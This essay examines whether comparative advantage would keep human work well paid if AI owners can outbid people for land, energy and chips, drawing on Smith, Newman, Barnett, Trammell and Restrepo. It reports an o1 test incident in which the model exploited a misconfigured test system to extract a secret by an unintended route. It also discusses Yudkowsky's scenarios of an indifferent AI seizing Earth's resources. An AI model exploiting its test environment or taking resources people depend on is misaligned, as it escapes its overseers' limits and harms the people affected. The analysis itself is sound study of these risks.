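# Competition for Land, Energy and Chips: An Objection to the Comparative-Advantage Case for Human Work

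## What does the comparative-advantage argument say, and when does it hold?

The comparative-advantage case for human work is that people could keep well-paid jobs even if artificial intelligence (AI) came to do every task better than they do. AI would be worth far more in some tasks than in others, so its owners would use it for those tasks and pay people to do the rest. Economists have used the same principle for two centuries to explain why rich countries trade with poor ones. The main objection to applying it to AI concerns land, energy and materials, which people need for food, housing and heat, and which the owners of AI can use to build and run more AI. Those owners might do better by acquiring these resources than by trading with the people who depend on them. They could acquire them by outbidding (lawfully paying more than others can) or by seizure (taking without the owner's consent).

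Whether people can find work, whether their wages cover the cost of living, and whether they have enough income from any source are separate questions. A full-time worker can earn too little to buy food, and a pensioner can live comfortably without a wage. Much of the dispute comes from using an argument about one of these questions to answer another.

### Hotdogs and buns

A producer has an *absolute advantage* in a good if it can make the good with fewer inputs than another producer. The *opportunity cost* of using a resource, such as an hour of work, is the value of its best alternative use. A producer has a *comparative advantage* in a good if it can make the good at a lower opportunity cost than another producer, even if the other producer has an absolute advantage in every good.

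Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and a critic of the optimistic case, gives a worked example of comparative advantage in MIRI's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*. Two countries each want 30 hotdogs and 30 buns, and Freedonia makes both faster than Sylvania does.

| | Hours for 10 hotdogs | Hours for 15 buns | Hours for 30 of each, alone | Hours for 30 of each, with trade |
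|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freedonia | 6 | 4 | 26 | 25 |
| Sylvania | 10 | 10 | 50 | 45 |

With trade, Freedonia makes 60 buns in 16 hours and 15 hotdogs in 9 hours, while Sylvania makes only hotdogs, 45 of them in 45 hours. Freedonia then swaps 30 buns for 15 of Sylvania's hotdogs. Each country ends up with the 30 buns and 30 hotdogs it wanted, and works fewer hours than it would have without trade.

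The saving comes from the gap in opportunity costs. The labor that makes one hotdog could have made 2.25 buns in Freedonia but only 1.5 in Sylvania. So Sylvania has the comparative advantage in hotdogs, even though it takes an hour to make one and Freedonia takes 36 minutes. They trade at two buns per hotdog, and any rate between 1.5 and 2.25 would leave both better off. Even if Freedonia's workers became a thousand times faster at both goods, they would still give up 2.25 buns for each hotdog they made, and Sylvania would still gain by selling hotdogs.

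This arithmetic assumes that the hours of labor exist without anyone paying to maintain them. The central point of MIRI's essay is that the sums work only if "everyone's labor just ontologically goes on existing". A Sylvanian whose daily work buys less food than they need will starve, even though making hotdogs is still their best option.

### Smith's doctor

A much-debated application to AI came in March 2024 from the economist and blogger Noah Smith (2024), in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*. He granted the technologists their premise, that AI may someday be better than people at every conceivable task, and still thought it possible, "perhaps even likely", that the vast majority of people would have good jobs. His first illustration is a venture capitalist called Marc, who types faster than any secretary and hires one anyway, because an hour of Marc's time is worth more spent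 on deals. (The example goes back through Greg Mankiw's textbook to Paul Samuelson.)

The secretary has a job because there is only one Marc. Smith calls a limit like this, which binds one producer but not the other, a *producer-specific constraint*. He proposes that the constraint for AI is compute, the computing capacity that chips supply. However fast the world's stock of compute grows, it is finite at any given moment, and human brains and muscles use none of it.

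In the 2026 repost of the essay in his newsletter, Noahpinion, Smith illustrates the argument with a numerical example. Suppose a gigaflop of compute can produce $1,000 of value by acting as a doctor for a one-hour appointment, or $2,000 by acting as an electrical engineer. A human doctor produces $200 in the same appointment. Using the AI as a doctor means giving up $2,000 to get $1,000. The human doctor gives up very little, since nothing else she could do with the hour is worth as much. She therefore keeps the appointment, even though the AI would produce five times as much value in it.

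That gives her a job, but Smith needs a further argument, about demand, to show that it would be a good one. He reasons that if AI raised output per person to $10 million a year, rich people would readily pay $300 for a haircut or $2,000 to see a doctor. He assumes that people own the AI and collect its profits, so that human customers have money to spend. His argument also requires AI to stay too expensive to give the same haircut for less.

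Many readers attacked that. Johannes Hoefler objected that compute would become exponentially cheaper, as microchips and solar panels had, and that abundant AI would make comparative advantage irrelevant. Smith answered in the comments on Noahpinion that this confuses physical cost with opportunity cost. More AI makes society richer, and the extra spending raises the value of AI's best uses. Diverting AI from those uses to see patients then has a higher opportunity cost than before, however cheap the chips and electricity are. On this view, society still has to choose among uses of AI, no matter how much AI it has.

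He is right that people would keep a comparative advantage in something. What it would pay is another matter, and a more general statement of the rule helps to separate the two. In November 2026 the economist Josh Hendrickson (2026), in *Is AI Taking All the Jobs?*, wrote it as an inequality. Let *w* be the wage, *c* the price of a unit of compute, and *L* and *A* the amounts of some task that a worker and a unit of compute can get through. People should do the task whenever

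*w*/*L* < *c*/*A*,

which is to say whenever labor costs less per unit of output than AI does. If AI improves at everything, firms want more compute and less labor, and wages fall relative to the price of compute until people are again the cheaper choice somewhere. Hendrickson takes this as a reason not to fear that machines will do everything, and he adds that cheap labor encourages firms to invent new uses for it.

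The same inequality applies to Smith's doctor if "five times better" means that the AI treats five patients an hour and she treats one. With compute at $2,000 an hour, AI treatment costs $400 a patient, and she easily undercuts it. If compute fell to $500 an hour, she could charge no more than $100 an hour, and if it fell to $50, no more than $10. She can keep her job at each of these prices, but at $10 an hour she probably cannot pay her rent. Hendrickson concedes in principle that if wages sink to subsistence, the lowest level on which a person can stay alive, comparative advantage is "hardly something to hang one's hat on".

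So the level of wages depends heavily on the price of compute, which depends on how fast the supply can grow. Another commenter on Noahpinion gave the example of an AI that costs one cent an hour to run. Its owners will have copies trade stocks until the billionth copy earns little, then have further copies work as doctors, and stop only when one more AI doctor brings in less than a cent an hour. A human doctor could compete by charging less than a cent. The AI still has an opportunity cost, but it has fallen to the cost of making another copy, as it would for any good that producers can multiply at will. Smith's reply to Hoefler had already included a condition that would rule this out, saying that comparative advantage is always relevant "as long as there's a producer-specific constraint".

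### A limit that binds AI alone

Energy does not meet that condition, as Smith said in 2024. People need it as much as data centers do. If owners of AI could get more compute just by using more energy, he wrote in the full text in Noahpinion, "it could make economic sense to starve human beings" to have more AI. Without anyone breaking the law, AI would become so valuable that its owners would bid the price of energy beyond what ordinary people could pay, which would also raise the price of fuel, manufactured goods and food. Besides the familiar case of the horse, he mentions two cases in which markets had a somewhat similar effect on people. Agribusiness takes most of the water in the Colorado River, and households in the area sometimes run short. In India in the late 1800s, growing cash crops is said to have worsened a famine that killed millions.

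Smith thought governments would probably step in before it came to that, but he doubted they would need to, because chips are so hard to make. His evidence was Rock's Law, the rule of thumb that the cost of a semiconductor factory, or fab, doubles every four years. Energy prices have not changed much over the long run, so the rising cost of fabs must come from other bottlenecks. He argued that these are specific to compute, so nobody can shift them between chipmaking and human consumption the way a utility can with electricity. If these bottlenecks last, they will limit the amount of AI while there is still energy left for people, and the doctor will keep both her job and her standard of living.

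This is reasonable in the short run, but much weaker as a long-run forecast. A programmer commenting on Noahpinion pointed out that AI's growth was limited by the capacity to manufacture high-bandwidth memory, and spare electricity can't relieve that shortage. But Rock's Law describes the price of one factory, so compute can become cheaper even as factories become more expensive. This happens if, for example, a new fab costs twice as much as the last and produces four times the computing capacity. Given time, investors can also relieve a shortage of chipmaking machinery or trained engineers, and they will do so as long as the extra chips are worth more than the expense.

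### Newman's question

Steve Newman, who blogs about AI, worried about the long run in *Conversation with Noah Smith*, an email exchange from 21 to 28 March 2024. He asked Smith to imagine being a "planetary overlord" who cares only about material wealth and has artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every kind of work people do. Newman asked why this overlord would spend anything on feeding, clothing and housing inefficient human workers when the same resources could build more chip fabs, and the solar panels and mining robots to support them. He argued that this investment would pay for itself fairly quickly.

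Newman accepted that compute is scarce at any given moment, but argued that the overlord can invest in ending the scarcity, in part by using the resources people live on. A farm robot could clear land for a fab. Farmland could hold solar panels, the materials that maintain houses could go into more robots, and the electricity that keeps people's lights on could power the construction. Smith compared the uses of an hour of AI, while Newman compared the uses of an acre or a kilowatt-hour. On Newman's comparison, employing the human doctor means giving up whatever else could be done with the resources that sustain her, which the doctor example leaves out.

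Smith conceded a lot in his replies to Newman. He compared the overlord to a textbook case in which one person owns every resource in the world from birth and everyone else starves. Economists must call that outcome Pareto optimal, their technical term for efficient, because feeding the others would make the owner worse off. Newman also asked about Rock's Law, and whether the world would keep building fabs anyway, using the previous generation of technology if the newest became too expensive for anyone to build. Smith replied, "Yep." On whether it would pay in the long run to put resources into turning energy into compute, he answered, "I don't know; that depends on technological considerations." The reassuring part of the 2024 essay therefore depends on an engineering question that Smith left open.

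Newman then drew up four points, and Smith agreed to them:

1. If some natural limit prevents people from efficiently devoting resources to ever more AIs, comparative advantage applies and there should be plenty of work.
2. An artificial limit, such as a cap on the energy that goes to data centers, would have the same result.
3. Governments could instead distribute wealth, for example by nationalizing natural resources. People might then have no jobs in the usual sense, but they would not need them.
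4. If none of this happens, some part of the population, potentially a large one, falls into misery. This should be quite avoidable by any of the other three routes.

Smith and Newman agreed on less than it may seem. The first two points concern work, but neither determines a wage. The third concerns income without work. They also did not agree about which case is likely. Newman told Smith that he did not expect any serious natural limit to arise in practice. In the comments on his own blog, Second Thoughts, he wrote more bluntly that once people and AIs need the same finite resource, people quickly become unable to pay for it. He thought it inevitable that such resources would exist, and named energy, raw materials and land. He added that if a law reserves energy for people, policy rather than comparative advantage is keeping them alive.

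Smith added to the fourth point that the bad outcome also requires AI to replace all human skills, since people who can do something AI cannot would stay valuable without any of the three remedies. He still expects such skills to last, and on Labor Day 2026 he predicted in Noahpinion that people will always have jobs keeping AI agents on track. That may be right, but it depends on people remaining better than AI at something, so it does not help in the case the 2024 essay set out to address, where they are better at nothing.

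When Smith reposted the essay on Noahpinion in 2026, he added an opening that put the condition first. He complained that most people had taken him to mean that human beings will definitely have plentiful, high-paying jobs. He had meant that they might, and that one reason they might is a limit on AI that does not apply to people. He named two candidates for this limit, scarce compute and restrictions on the energy and land that data centers can use, and said that both come down to some restriction on data centers. He now wrote that the real economic danger is that AI will "gobble up all the land and energy" and leave too little for people. The passage on Rock's Law is still later in the essay, but Smith does not rely on it in the opening and calls for laws instead.

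In the newsletter *AI's big messaging pivot* of 5 May 2026, Smith (2026) argues more starkly that if AI becomes better than people at all tasks, human labor will have value only through comparative advantage. Smith writes that this value "goes down and down" as data centers multiply and compete with people for land, food and energy.

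## Why could AI's owners gain more from the resources than from trade?

The idea that AI might have other uses for the resources people live on is older than Smith's essay. Its best-known statement is in Yudkowsky's chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), edited by Bostrom and Cirkovic. He wrote that such an AI would neither hate nor love people, but that they are "made out of atoms that it can use for something else". The more familiar wording, in which the AI "does not hate you, nor does it love you", comes from a manuscript version.

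In the chapter, Yudkowsky was writing about an AI with molecular nanotechnology, not about markets. Molecular nanotechnology means tiny machines that build things atom by atom, including copies of themselves. He sketched how an AI might develop it in about a week, by emailing DNA sequences to laboratories and persuading somebody to mix the vials that came back. An AI that powerful, he wrote, need not bother with "subtle economic coercion", since it would take what it wanted.

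He put the remark in economic terms in March 2016, in an exchange with the economist Bryan Caplan. His example was a "paperclip maximizer", a hypothetical AI whose only goal is to make paperclips. For such an AI, the opportunity cost of leaving a person alive is the paperclips it could have made from that person's atoms. Caplan fully accepted this point, but he rejected the prospect of a sudden leap in AI's abilities and found dangerous AIs no scarier than the dangerous governments that already exist.

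A human body is worth little, though, compared with the farmland, sunlight and fuel that sustain it. *But why would the AI kill us*, an essay that quotes the remark, points out that the biosphere contains energy, which animals get by eating plants and one another.

### What the doctor's upkeep could run

Newman's objection can be put into the figures of Smith's example, in which the doctor produces $200 of value in an hour and a gigaflop of compute produces $2,000 as an electrical engineer. Suppose that the land, power and materials that sustain the doctor for that hour could run one more gigaflop. Whoever controls them can then choose between $200 of medicine and $2,000 of engineering, minus the cost of the extra equipment. If *k* is the hourly cost of that equipment, replacing the doctor pays whenever

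2,000 − *k* > 200,

that is, whenever the equipment costs less than $1,800.

This example is only an illustration, because Smith picked his figures for convenience and the assumption that the resources sustaining one doctor could run exactly one gigaflop is arbitrary. The value of an extra gigaflop also falls as owners add more and use up the best engineering work. With equipment at $500 an hour, replacing the doctor would stop being profitable once an extra gigaflop was worth less than $700. But on Smith's figures AI is also the better doctor, so when good engineering work runs out, the new gigaflop can take over her appointment and produce $1,000 instead of her $200. Replacing her therefore remains profitable until AI is so plentiful that even its medical work is worth little.

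In a market, this replacement would happen through prices. With equipment at $500, a data center could pay up to $1,500 for the resources that sustain her for an hour. If she has only her wage to live on, she can pay $200 at most. (If she happens to own the land, the same bidding makes her rich.)

This complicates Smith's reply to Hoefler in Noahpinion, that AI's opportunity cost rises as society grows richer. That opportunity cost is the $2,000, and as it rises, an owner can offer more for the doctor's share of land and power. She is protected instead by a high equipment cost, *k*. If nobody can make more chips, buyers will bid up the price of existing ones until equipment costs take most of what a gigaflop earns. If equipment costs $1,900 an hour, the data center's owner can offer only $100 for her resources, and she can outbid him.

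### Buying and taking

The doctor loses her resources to a higher bidder, while the people in Yudkowsky's chapter lose theirs to an AI that pays nothing. Writers on both sides often treat these cases as the same, but they depend on different premises.

For AI's human owners to outbid other people for land and energy, they must be able to turn those resources into compute at a profit, most people must have little income apart from wages, and governments must let the highest bidder win. This does not require the AI to be hostile or disobedient, or the owners to wish anyone harm.

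Whether an AI seizes resources depends instead on its motives and power. It must want the resources more than it cares about the people who depend on them, and it must be able to take them despite any resistance from police, armies and other AIs. If it can, wages and land titles make no difference. Landowners would get richer if other people were outbid for land, but they are as exposed to seizure as everyone else.

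Smith imagines a few AI owners seizing resources by using robot armies to overthrow governments while most people starve, but he thinks this is unlikely. He takes more seriously the possibility that AI will come to own the means of production itself. An AI that owned its earnings could legally outbid people for resources, and no human owner would collect the proceeds.

Evidence for one route may be of little use in judging the other. For example, a model that disobeys its developers is a reason to worry about seizure, but it is almost no help in predicting the price of farmland.

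### Seventy-seven dollars of sunlight

A common reply to the seizure argument is that the universe is full of resources, so a powerful AI would not need Earth's. One reader of Caplan's post argued that killing people is an inefficient way to get resources and that an indifferent AI might as well move into space. The reader also quoted the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber's observation that people are much smarter than ants and have not exterminated them.

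Yudkowsky, in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (2024), answered the version of this reply popular among "e/accs", people who want AI to advance as fast as possible. He supposes that superintelligences, AIs far more capable than any human being, can surround the Sun with a shell of solar collectors. Leaving a hole in the shell so that sunlight still reaches Earth would cost them very little. Earth's radius *r* is about 6.4 million meters and its distance from the Sun *d* is about 150 billion meters, so the planet intercepts

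*r*² / 4*d*² ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

of the Sun's light, or about one part in two billion. The same fraction of the $170 billion fortune of Bernard Arnault, the luxury-goods magnate, is about $77. Arnault will not send you $77 just because he can easily afford it, and Yudkowsky expects the same of a superintelligence that has no interest in people.

Yudkowsky compares people buying the sunlight to getting $77 from Arnault by selling him an Oreo. Even if Arnault wants a cookie, would get more than $77 of enjoyment from it, and knows that you have one, he will pay that much only if he can't get one for less elsewhere. Similarly, people could buy their sunlight only if they used it to make something that a superintelligence valued more than whatever it could make with that light itself. Yudkowsky thinks this would be rather odd.

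The argument from comparative advantage assumes that both parties survive. It shows that trading with your neighbor is better than ignoring them, but not that it is better than taking their land. Yudkowsky's historical example is the European settlement of the Americas, where the labor of the native peoples was not necessarily worth more to the newcomers than the land they lived on.

I think this reasoning holds for an AI that is completely indifferent to people and always wants more energy, so it depends mostly on those two premises. Yudkowsky says much the same about the first. Arnault could easily spend $77 on something he wanted, and a human body runs on about 100 watts, so 800 gigawatts would keep everyone's body going. (Growing the food takes far more sunlight than that, since crops store only about a percent of the light that falls on them.) With so little needed, even a slight preference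 for keeping people alive might be enough to save them.

Yudkowsky's second premise is that AIs will not settle for a modest amount of energy. He bases this partly on an incident from 2024, when OpenAI was testing its o1 model on a computer-security exercise. The program that o1 was supposed to break into failed to start. The model found a misconfigured part of the test system, used it to start a fresh copy of the program, and had that copy print the secret text o1 was supposed to find. Yudkowsky thinks this kind of persistence is part of what makes an AI good at hard problems. He argues that companies will keep building more persistent AIs because they are more profitable, and that an easygoing AI might build a less easygoing successor.

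The incident shows a model taking unexpected steps toward a goal that its testers had set, which is weak evidence that an AI would try to capture all of the Sun's energy. His commercial argument seems stronger to me because it requires only one AI that keeps expanding, if nothing stops it.

The astronomical comparison also understates how much an AI would at first give up by sparing Earth. The sunlight reaching Earth is a trivial share of the Sun's output only for an AI that can already collect the rest. Until then, nearly all the land, power and ore within reach is on Earth, and leaving people what they use would mean giving up much more than one part in two billion of those resources.

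### Can chips stay scarce while factories make more of them?

The outbidding argument depends on the cost of equipment, so it matters whether chips can stay expensive as the supply grows. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, presents this problem as a trilemma built from two principles that most economists accept. The first is that the amount of work to be done is not fixed. When the number of workers grows, people find new productive uses for the extra labor, so labor keeps its value in the long run. The second is that when demand for a manufactured product grows, producers expand and get better at making it, so its price tends to fall.

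AGI is both labor and a manufactured product, so an AI worker's output should stay valuable however many of them there are, while the cost of making and running one should keep falling. Suppose an AI worker earns $50 an hour and costs $1 an hour to run. Investors will build more as fast as they can, and the gap cannot last in any ordinary equilibrium. So either the value of labor falls, or the cost of AI stays high, or neither happens and the economy grows at an unprecedented rate.

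Smith's optimistic case depends on the cost of AI staying high. He fully accepts the first principle, because he expects a richer society will always find valuable new uses for AI. He makes an exception to the second for chips. If the value of labor falls, human wages fall with it, because people are selling the same thing as the AIs.

During explosive growth, chips could stay scarce for years because buyers want more than factories can supply, and human workers might do very well in the meantime. But this scarcity would also make every new chip extremely profitable, giving investors a strong reason to build factories and power stations. The profits would pay for an expansion that eventually ends the workers' protection, and growth would continue until it ran into something that nobody can manufacture more of, such as land.

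### What happened to the horses

The economics writer Maxwell Tabarrok made a case similar to Smith's in *AGI Will Not Make Labor Worthless*. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replied in January 2025. By Tabarrok's account, Mowshowitz basically accepted the literal claim that human labor would keep some value, but argued that this value might well be less than the cost of staying alive. Other readers asked about horses, which must have had a comparative advantage in something when engines arrived.

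Comparative advantage did horses little good. American farms had about 25 million horses and mules in 1920 and about 3 million in 1960. Horses did well for a while after the railways came, because trains made their work more useful. Their numbers collapsed only after cars, trucks and tractors could do the work that trains could not. *On Comparative Advantage and AGI* notes that people still keep horses for entertainment, but far fewer of them. No economic law guarantees a job for everyone who wants one, or a wage above any given level.

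In Noahpinion, Smith explained the collapse as a contest for resources. Horses needed stables on urban land and a great deal of human care, and once motor vehicles appeared, people had more profitable uses for both. Horses could still pull carts, but their work no longer covered the cost of the stable. Feed was not the main problem, because calories were getting cheaper.

Tabarrok gave three reasons to think that people would fare better.

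His first reason is that engines were nearly *perfect substitutes* for horses, meaning they could replace horses at the same rate in every task. If an engine is 100 times better than a horse at both hauling and plowing, the horse has nothing to specialize in. AI's lead over people will probably vary a lot from task to task. Tabarrok points out that even college graduates and less educated workers are not perfect substitutes. When two kinds of worker are imperfect substitutes, adding more of one raises what the other can physically produce, because each can specialize. He concedes that wages may still fall if automation lowers the price of what people make by more than it raises their output.

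His readers doubted that engines could have been better than horses by the same factor at everything, since horses reproduce, repair themselves, find their own fuel and come with something close to an autopilot. One of them also asked why perfect substitution should matter at all, since a buyer just wants the cheapest way to get a job done. Another reader gave the example of an AI that runs on 10 watts and is 1,000 times as good as the best programmer, but only twice as good as the best economist. Humans then have a comparative advantage in economics. But the best human economist does half the work of a 10-watt AI, so if AIs cost nothing beyond their electricity, an employer will pay the economist at most the price of 5 watts. The economist needs about 100 watts to live. So even when uneven ability gives people a comparative advantage in some job, that job may pay too little to live on.

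Real AIs need hardware as well as electricity, which raises what an employer would pay for the economist. How much this helps the economist depends on how quickly producers can supply more AIs. Another commenter thought Tabarrok had missed the main lesson of the horse, which is that engines replaced horses because factories could mass-produce them. Wherever an engine was even slightly better, manufacturers could make more engines faster and more cheaply than anyone could breed horses. By this commenter's rough figures, a new human worker takes about 20 years and $300,000 to produce, while a new AI worker takes about 20 minutes. The 20 minutes covers only starting another copy on an existing chip, so the commenter's argument depends on the supply of chips. But chip factories can expand a good deal faster than a generation of children grows up.

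Tabarrok's second reason is that people can use new technology and horses could not. Farmers still earn a living even though food has become cheap, because a farmer with a tractor produces so much more, and a horse can't drive a tractor. This distinguishes people from horses, but less clearly from AI. If AI does everything better, it also drives the tractor better, and the tractor's owner has no reason to hire a person unless the person costs less. New tools would raise human wages mainly in jobs where people still worked better with the tools than AI did, and under Smith's premise there are no such jobs.

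The third reason is that people own the AIs and will spend the gains on things that people make. When machines made farming and transport cheaper, the extra income went to goods and services that horses could not provide. People can adapt to provide whatever the new income is spent on, and Tabarrok expects much of it to go to the least automated work. He notes that Google has saved everyone a great deal of effort, yet nobody spends much of their income on it, and they spend it on restaurants and health care instead. He also expects demand for handmade luxuries and for the company of other people.

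One of Tabarrok's sharpest critics asked him to imagine robots that look and feel exactly like people, do everything better and use less energy than a human body. The critic thought Tabarrok's first two reasons would immediately fail in such a world, but conceded that the third would still hold. Another reader objected that people own the AIs only for now.

The third reason also helps some people more than others. The owners of AI would have an income even if no one hired them. People who own nothing would depend on how much the owners wanted human service, and would have to buy food and housing at prices affected by data centers' demand for land and energy.

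## When would competition for resources push wages below the cost of living?

The horse and the economist competing with a 10-watt AI are cases where work pays less than it costs to stay alive. Whether people in general would end up there depends on how wages respond when the number of AIs grows and the supply of land does not. Matthew Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, an article for the research group Epoch AI, answers with a standard formula for an economy's output:

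*Y* = *A* · *L*ᵃ · *K*ᵇ · *W*ᶜ

*Y* is output, *L* is labor, *K* is capital such as machines and roads, *W* is land, and *A* is the level of technology. The exponents are positive and add up to one, so doubling labor, capital and land together doubles output. Land stands for any *fixed factor*, an input that investment cannot increase. Barnett counts each AGI as one more worker.

In a competitive market, each input earns its *marginal product*, the extra output from one more unit of it. With this formula, the wage is *aY*/*L* and the rent on a unit of land is *cY*/*W*.

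### A hundred times as many workers

The following example uses Barnett's formula, but the numbers are not his. Let *a* = 0.6, *b* = 0.3 and *c* = 0.1, so that workers receive 60% of income and landowners 10%. Suppose AGI makes the workforce 100 times as large, capital grows by the same factor, and land and technology stay the same.

Output rises by a factor of 100^0.9, or about 63, but 100 times as many workers share it, so the wage falls to 63% of its old level. Land rent rises 63-fold. An hour's pay therefore buys one hundredth as much land as before.

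Better technology can undo the first of these changes. If *A* rises by 58%, the wage buys as many goods as it used to. But land rent is then 100 times its old level, and an hour's pay still buys one hundredth as much land. Dividing the wage by the rent shows why:

wage / rent = (*a*/*c*) · (*W*/*L*)

*A* has dropped out, because general technical progress raises wages and rents in the same proportion.

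People don't eat land, of course. If food took the same mix of inputs as everything else, only the 63% would matter. Farming uses more land than most work does, though, so suppose that land makes up a share *s* of a farm's costs. The amount of food that an hour's pay can buy is then multiplied by

*F* · (1/100)ˢ,

where *F* is the improvement in farming itself. With *s* at one half and no improvement, a wage buys a tenth as much food. Faster chips and cheaper cars do nothing about this. Farmers would have to get ten times as much food from the same inputs, or find methods that need much less land.

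### How much does land matter?

Wages measured in goods fall slowly. When labor and capital both grow *n*-fold, Barnett's formula multiplies the wage by *n*⁻ᶜ. If *c* is 0.1, labor and capital would have to grow about a thousandfold to halve the wage, and about ten trillion-fold to cut it by 95%.

The economist Philip Trammell, writing on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2025, also thinks the land effect is weak, because the owners of natural resources receive a relatively small share of output today. He therefore accepts the usual assumption that doubling labor and capital roughly doubles output, "as long as we're not too far from current margins".

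That condition matters a great deal here. Barnett's formula keeps landowners' share of income at 10% however scarce land becomes, which amounts to assuming that producers can always replace land with labor and machines fairly easily. Suppose they can't. Let *X* be labor and capital combined, start *X* and *W* at 1, and let output be

*Y* = 1 / (0.1/*W* + 0.9/*X*).

Landowners again start with 10% of income. But when the price of land rises by 10% relative to other inputs, producers cut their relative use of it by about 5%, instead of about 10% as under Barnett's formula. After the same hundredfold expansion, output is only nine times as high, landowners take 92% of it, and the wage is less than 1% of its old level.

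These two economies look the same today, since both pay a tenth of their income to landowners. But in one, wages eventually fall by an amount that many workers in rich countries could manage, while in the other they fall so low that almost nobody could survive on them. The small share of income that goes to natural resources now is therefore a good reason to expect little trouble from the first few doublings of AI labor, but it is poor evidence about the effects of a hundredfold increase.

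### Barnett's odds

Barnett thinks a shortage of land or capital could hold wages down, and in the near term he worries more about capital. If AGIs multiplied a hundredfold before anyone built more factories and roads, the wage would fall to 16% of its old level under his formula with the same exponents. He finds it plausible that AGIs could outpace physical capital in this way because the world's computing capacity doubles every few years, whereas doubling the American railroad network would be a huge undertaking.

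He admits this is too simple, since AGIs would also build infrastructure and do research. He thinks wages could hold up or rise for many years after AGI arrives, because technology would improve faster than land and capital became scarce.

He is pessimistic about the long run because he thinks technology cannot improve forever. Productivity growth of 1% a year for 30,000 years would multiply output per unit of input by about 10¹²⁹, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once progress slows, each additional AGI lowers wages, much as each additional peasant did before the Industrial Revolution.

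In one respect people would be worse off than those peasants. When wages fell below subsistence in an economy of human workers, people starved, labor became scarce, and wages rose back to that level. With AGIs doing most of the work, a smaller human population would barely change the supply of labor. Wages could keep falling until they reached the cost of running an AGI, which Barnett expects to be lower than the cost of feeding a person.

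In January 2025 he guessed that wages had a 1 in 3 chance of falling below subsistence within 20 years, and a 2 in 3 chance within 100. He did not calculate these odds from the formula, and they also reflect his judgment about regulations that protect workers, customers who prefer to deal with people, and a period in which few people would trust AGIs to manage or govern. Since he expects land and energy to become the main constraints only in the long run, the 20-year figure probably reflects slow-growing capital more than competition for land.

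The odds also apply only to wages. Barnett is broadly optimistic about how people would live, because he expects them to have income from investments, government welfare and charity.

### Trammell's conditions

Trammell asks which assumptions are needed for full automation to lower wages at all. He defines full automation as the point where AI and robots can produce everything people consume, with inputs that cost less than the human labor they replace. In almost any economic model, output would then rise and workers' share of it would fall. Whether wages rise or fall depends on which change is larger.

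One thing that matters is whether AI is a perfect substitute for people. Another is *returns to scale*, or how output responds when labor and capital grow in the same proportion. Returns are decreasing if doubling both less than doubles output, as happens when land runs short. With capital plentiful and no separate improvement in people's own productivity, Trammell gets these results:

| | AI is an imperfect substitute for people | AI is a perfect substitute for people |
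|---|---|---|
| Decreasing returns | Wages could rise or fall | Wages fall |
| Constant returns | Wages rise | Wages could rise or fall |
| Increasing returns | Wages rise | Wages rise |

Wages reliably fall only in the top right-hand cell. For example, if an economy's output is the square root of the total number of workers, human and artificial, a hundredfold increase in workers raises output tenfold and cuts each worker's marginal product to a tenth of its previous level. If output were instead proportional to the number of workers, adding artificial workers would leave the wage unchanged.

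The left-hand column applies if Tabarrok is right that AI and people will be imperfect substitutes, but decreasing returns can still lower wages.

Trammell thinks people without an economics background tend to forget the condition about returns. They ask why anyone would hire them at a decent wage when a robot can do the job for a kilowatt-hour of electricity. He answers that under constant returns, a kilowatt-hour sells for a high price because it can now produce a lot of valuable goods, and a person who does the same work can charge as much.

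This is a good answer if power companies can keep expanding. If they can't, the person may be no better off than the economist competing with a 10-watt AI. But in that case energy is a fixed factor and returns are decreasing, so this case belongs in the top row of the table.

Economists, in Trammell's experience, make a different mistake. They assume that if AI complements people even slightly, and land is no obstacle, more capital can't lower wages. It can, if the capital moves elsewhere. He imagines an economy with two sectors, one that uses only capital and one in which people work with equipment:

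*Y* = *A*(1 − *z*)*K* + (*zK*)^α (*BL*)^(1−α)

Here *z* is the share of capital that goes to the sector with workers, *B* is how productive the workers are, and α measures how much that sector relies on equipment. Investors divide their capital so that the last dollar earns the same return in both sectors. When *A* rises, the automated sector offers a higher return, so investors move capital out of the sector with workers until the returns are equal again.

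If α is one third, a hundredfold rise in *A* leaves workers with a thousandth of the equipment they had and cuts their wage to a tenth of what it was. If *B* also rises tenfold, the wage doesn't change.

This too is competition for resources, but for steel, builders and investment instead of land, and it could begin long before land ran short. In the comments under the post, Barnett wrote that Trammell's conditions for falling wages were almost exactly his own, though Trammell seemed to find them less likely or to be reserving judgment. Trammell replied that he might be the more pessimistic of the two because of the possibility of capital moving away from workers.

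### A zone without AGI

A theorem in *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo 2025) seems to rule out a general fall in wages. Pascual Restrepo, a Yale economist, assumes that some finite amount of compute can replicate every kind of human work and that the supply of compute grows without limit. In the long run, people then earn at most the value of the compute needed to replace them. Their share of total income shrinks toward zero, but total wages never fall below their level before AGI. (Restrepo discloses that he has been on the Economic Advisory Council of the AI company Anthropic since May 2025.)

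His proof uses a thought experiment in which a representative 1% of workers move to a zone where everyone works exactly as people did before AGI.

1. Under constant returns, the zone produces 1% of what the old economy produced. All of the old economy's income went to wages, because in the model it had no compute, so the zone produces 1% of the old wage total.
2. The rest of the economy loses what these workers were adding to output, which in a competitive market is 1% of today's wage total.
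3. A competitive economy already gets as much output as it can from its resources, so setting up the zone cannot raise output.
4. The zone therefore can't produce more than the rest of the economy loses, and today's wage total must be at least as high as the old one.

The theorem covers the total, so particular groups of workers can still lose. It also compares AGI with a world that has no automation by compute. Neil Thompson, Danial Lashkari and Omeed Maghzian, the paper's official discussants, doubt that the theorem settles what would happen to workers who start from today's partly automated economy. Their *Discussion* (2025) calls the benefits to workers "much less assured".

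Restrepo's argument assumes that compute and human skill are the only scarce inputs, and that the people in the zone need no fields, fuel or ore. He acknowledges that if the economy relies on other finite resources, "the logic breaks down", because the zone has to compete with the AGI economy for them.

Barnett's formula gives an idea of how badly it can break down. In the hundredfold example, suppose the zone has 1% of the original workers and needs 1% of the original capital and land. Before AGI, rent took 10% of what these people produced. Now that rents have risen 63-fold, the zone owes its landlords more than six times its entire output. (If its residents own their land they owe nothing, and Restrepo argues in a footnote that wages and land income together would still rise.)

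In *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, a podcast episode on the paper, Benzell and Fradkin discuss the same weakness. Benzell compares the zone to the old idea that anyone can go into the forest, take some wood and make a knife, but a very powerful AI might need that wood first. He still gave a 70% chance that real wages would be higher a century after AGI than they are today, and 71% after going through Restrepo's argument.

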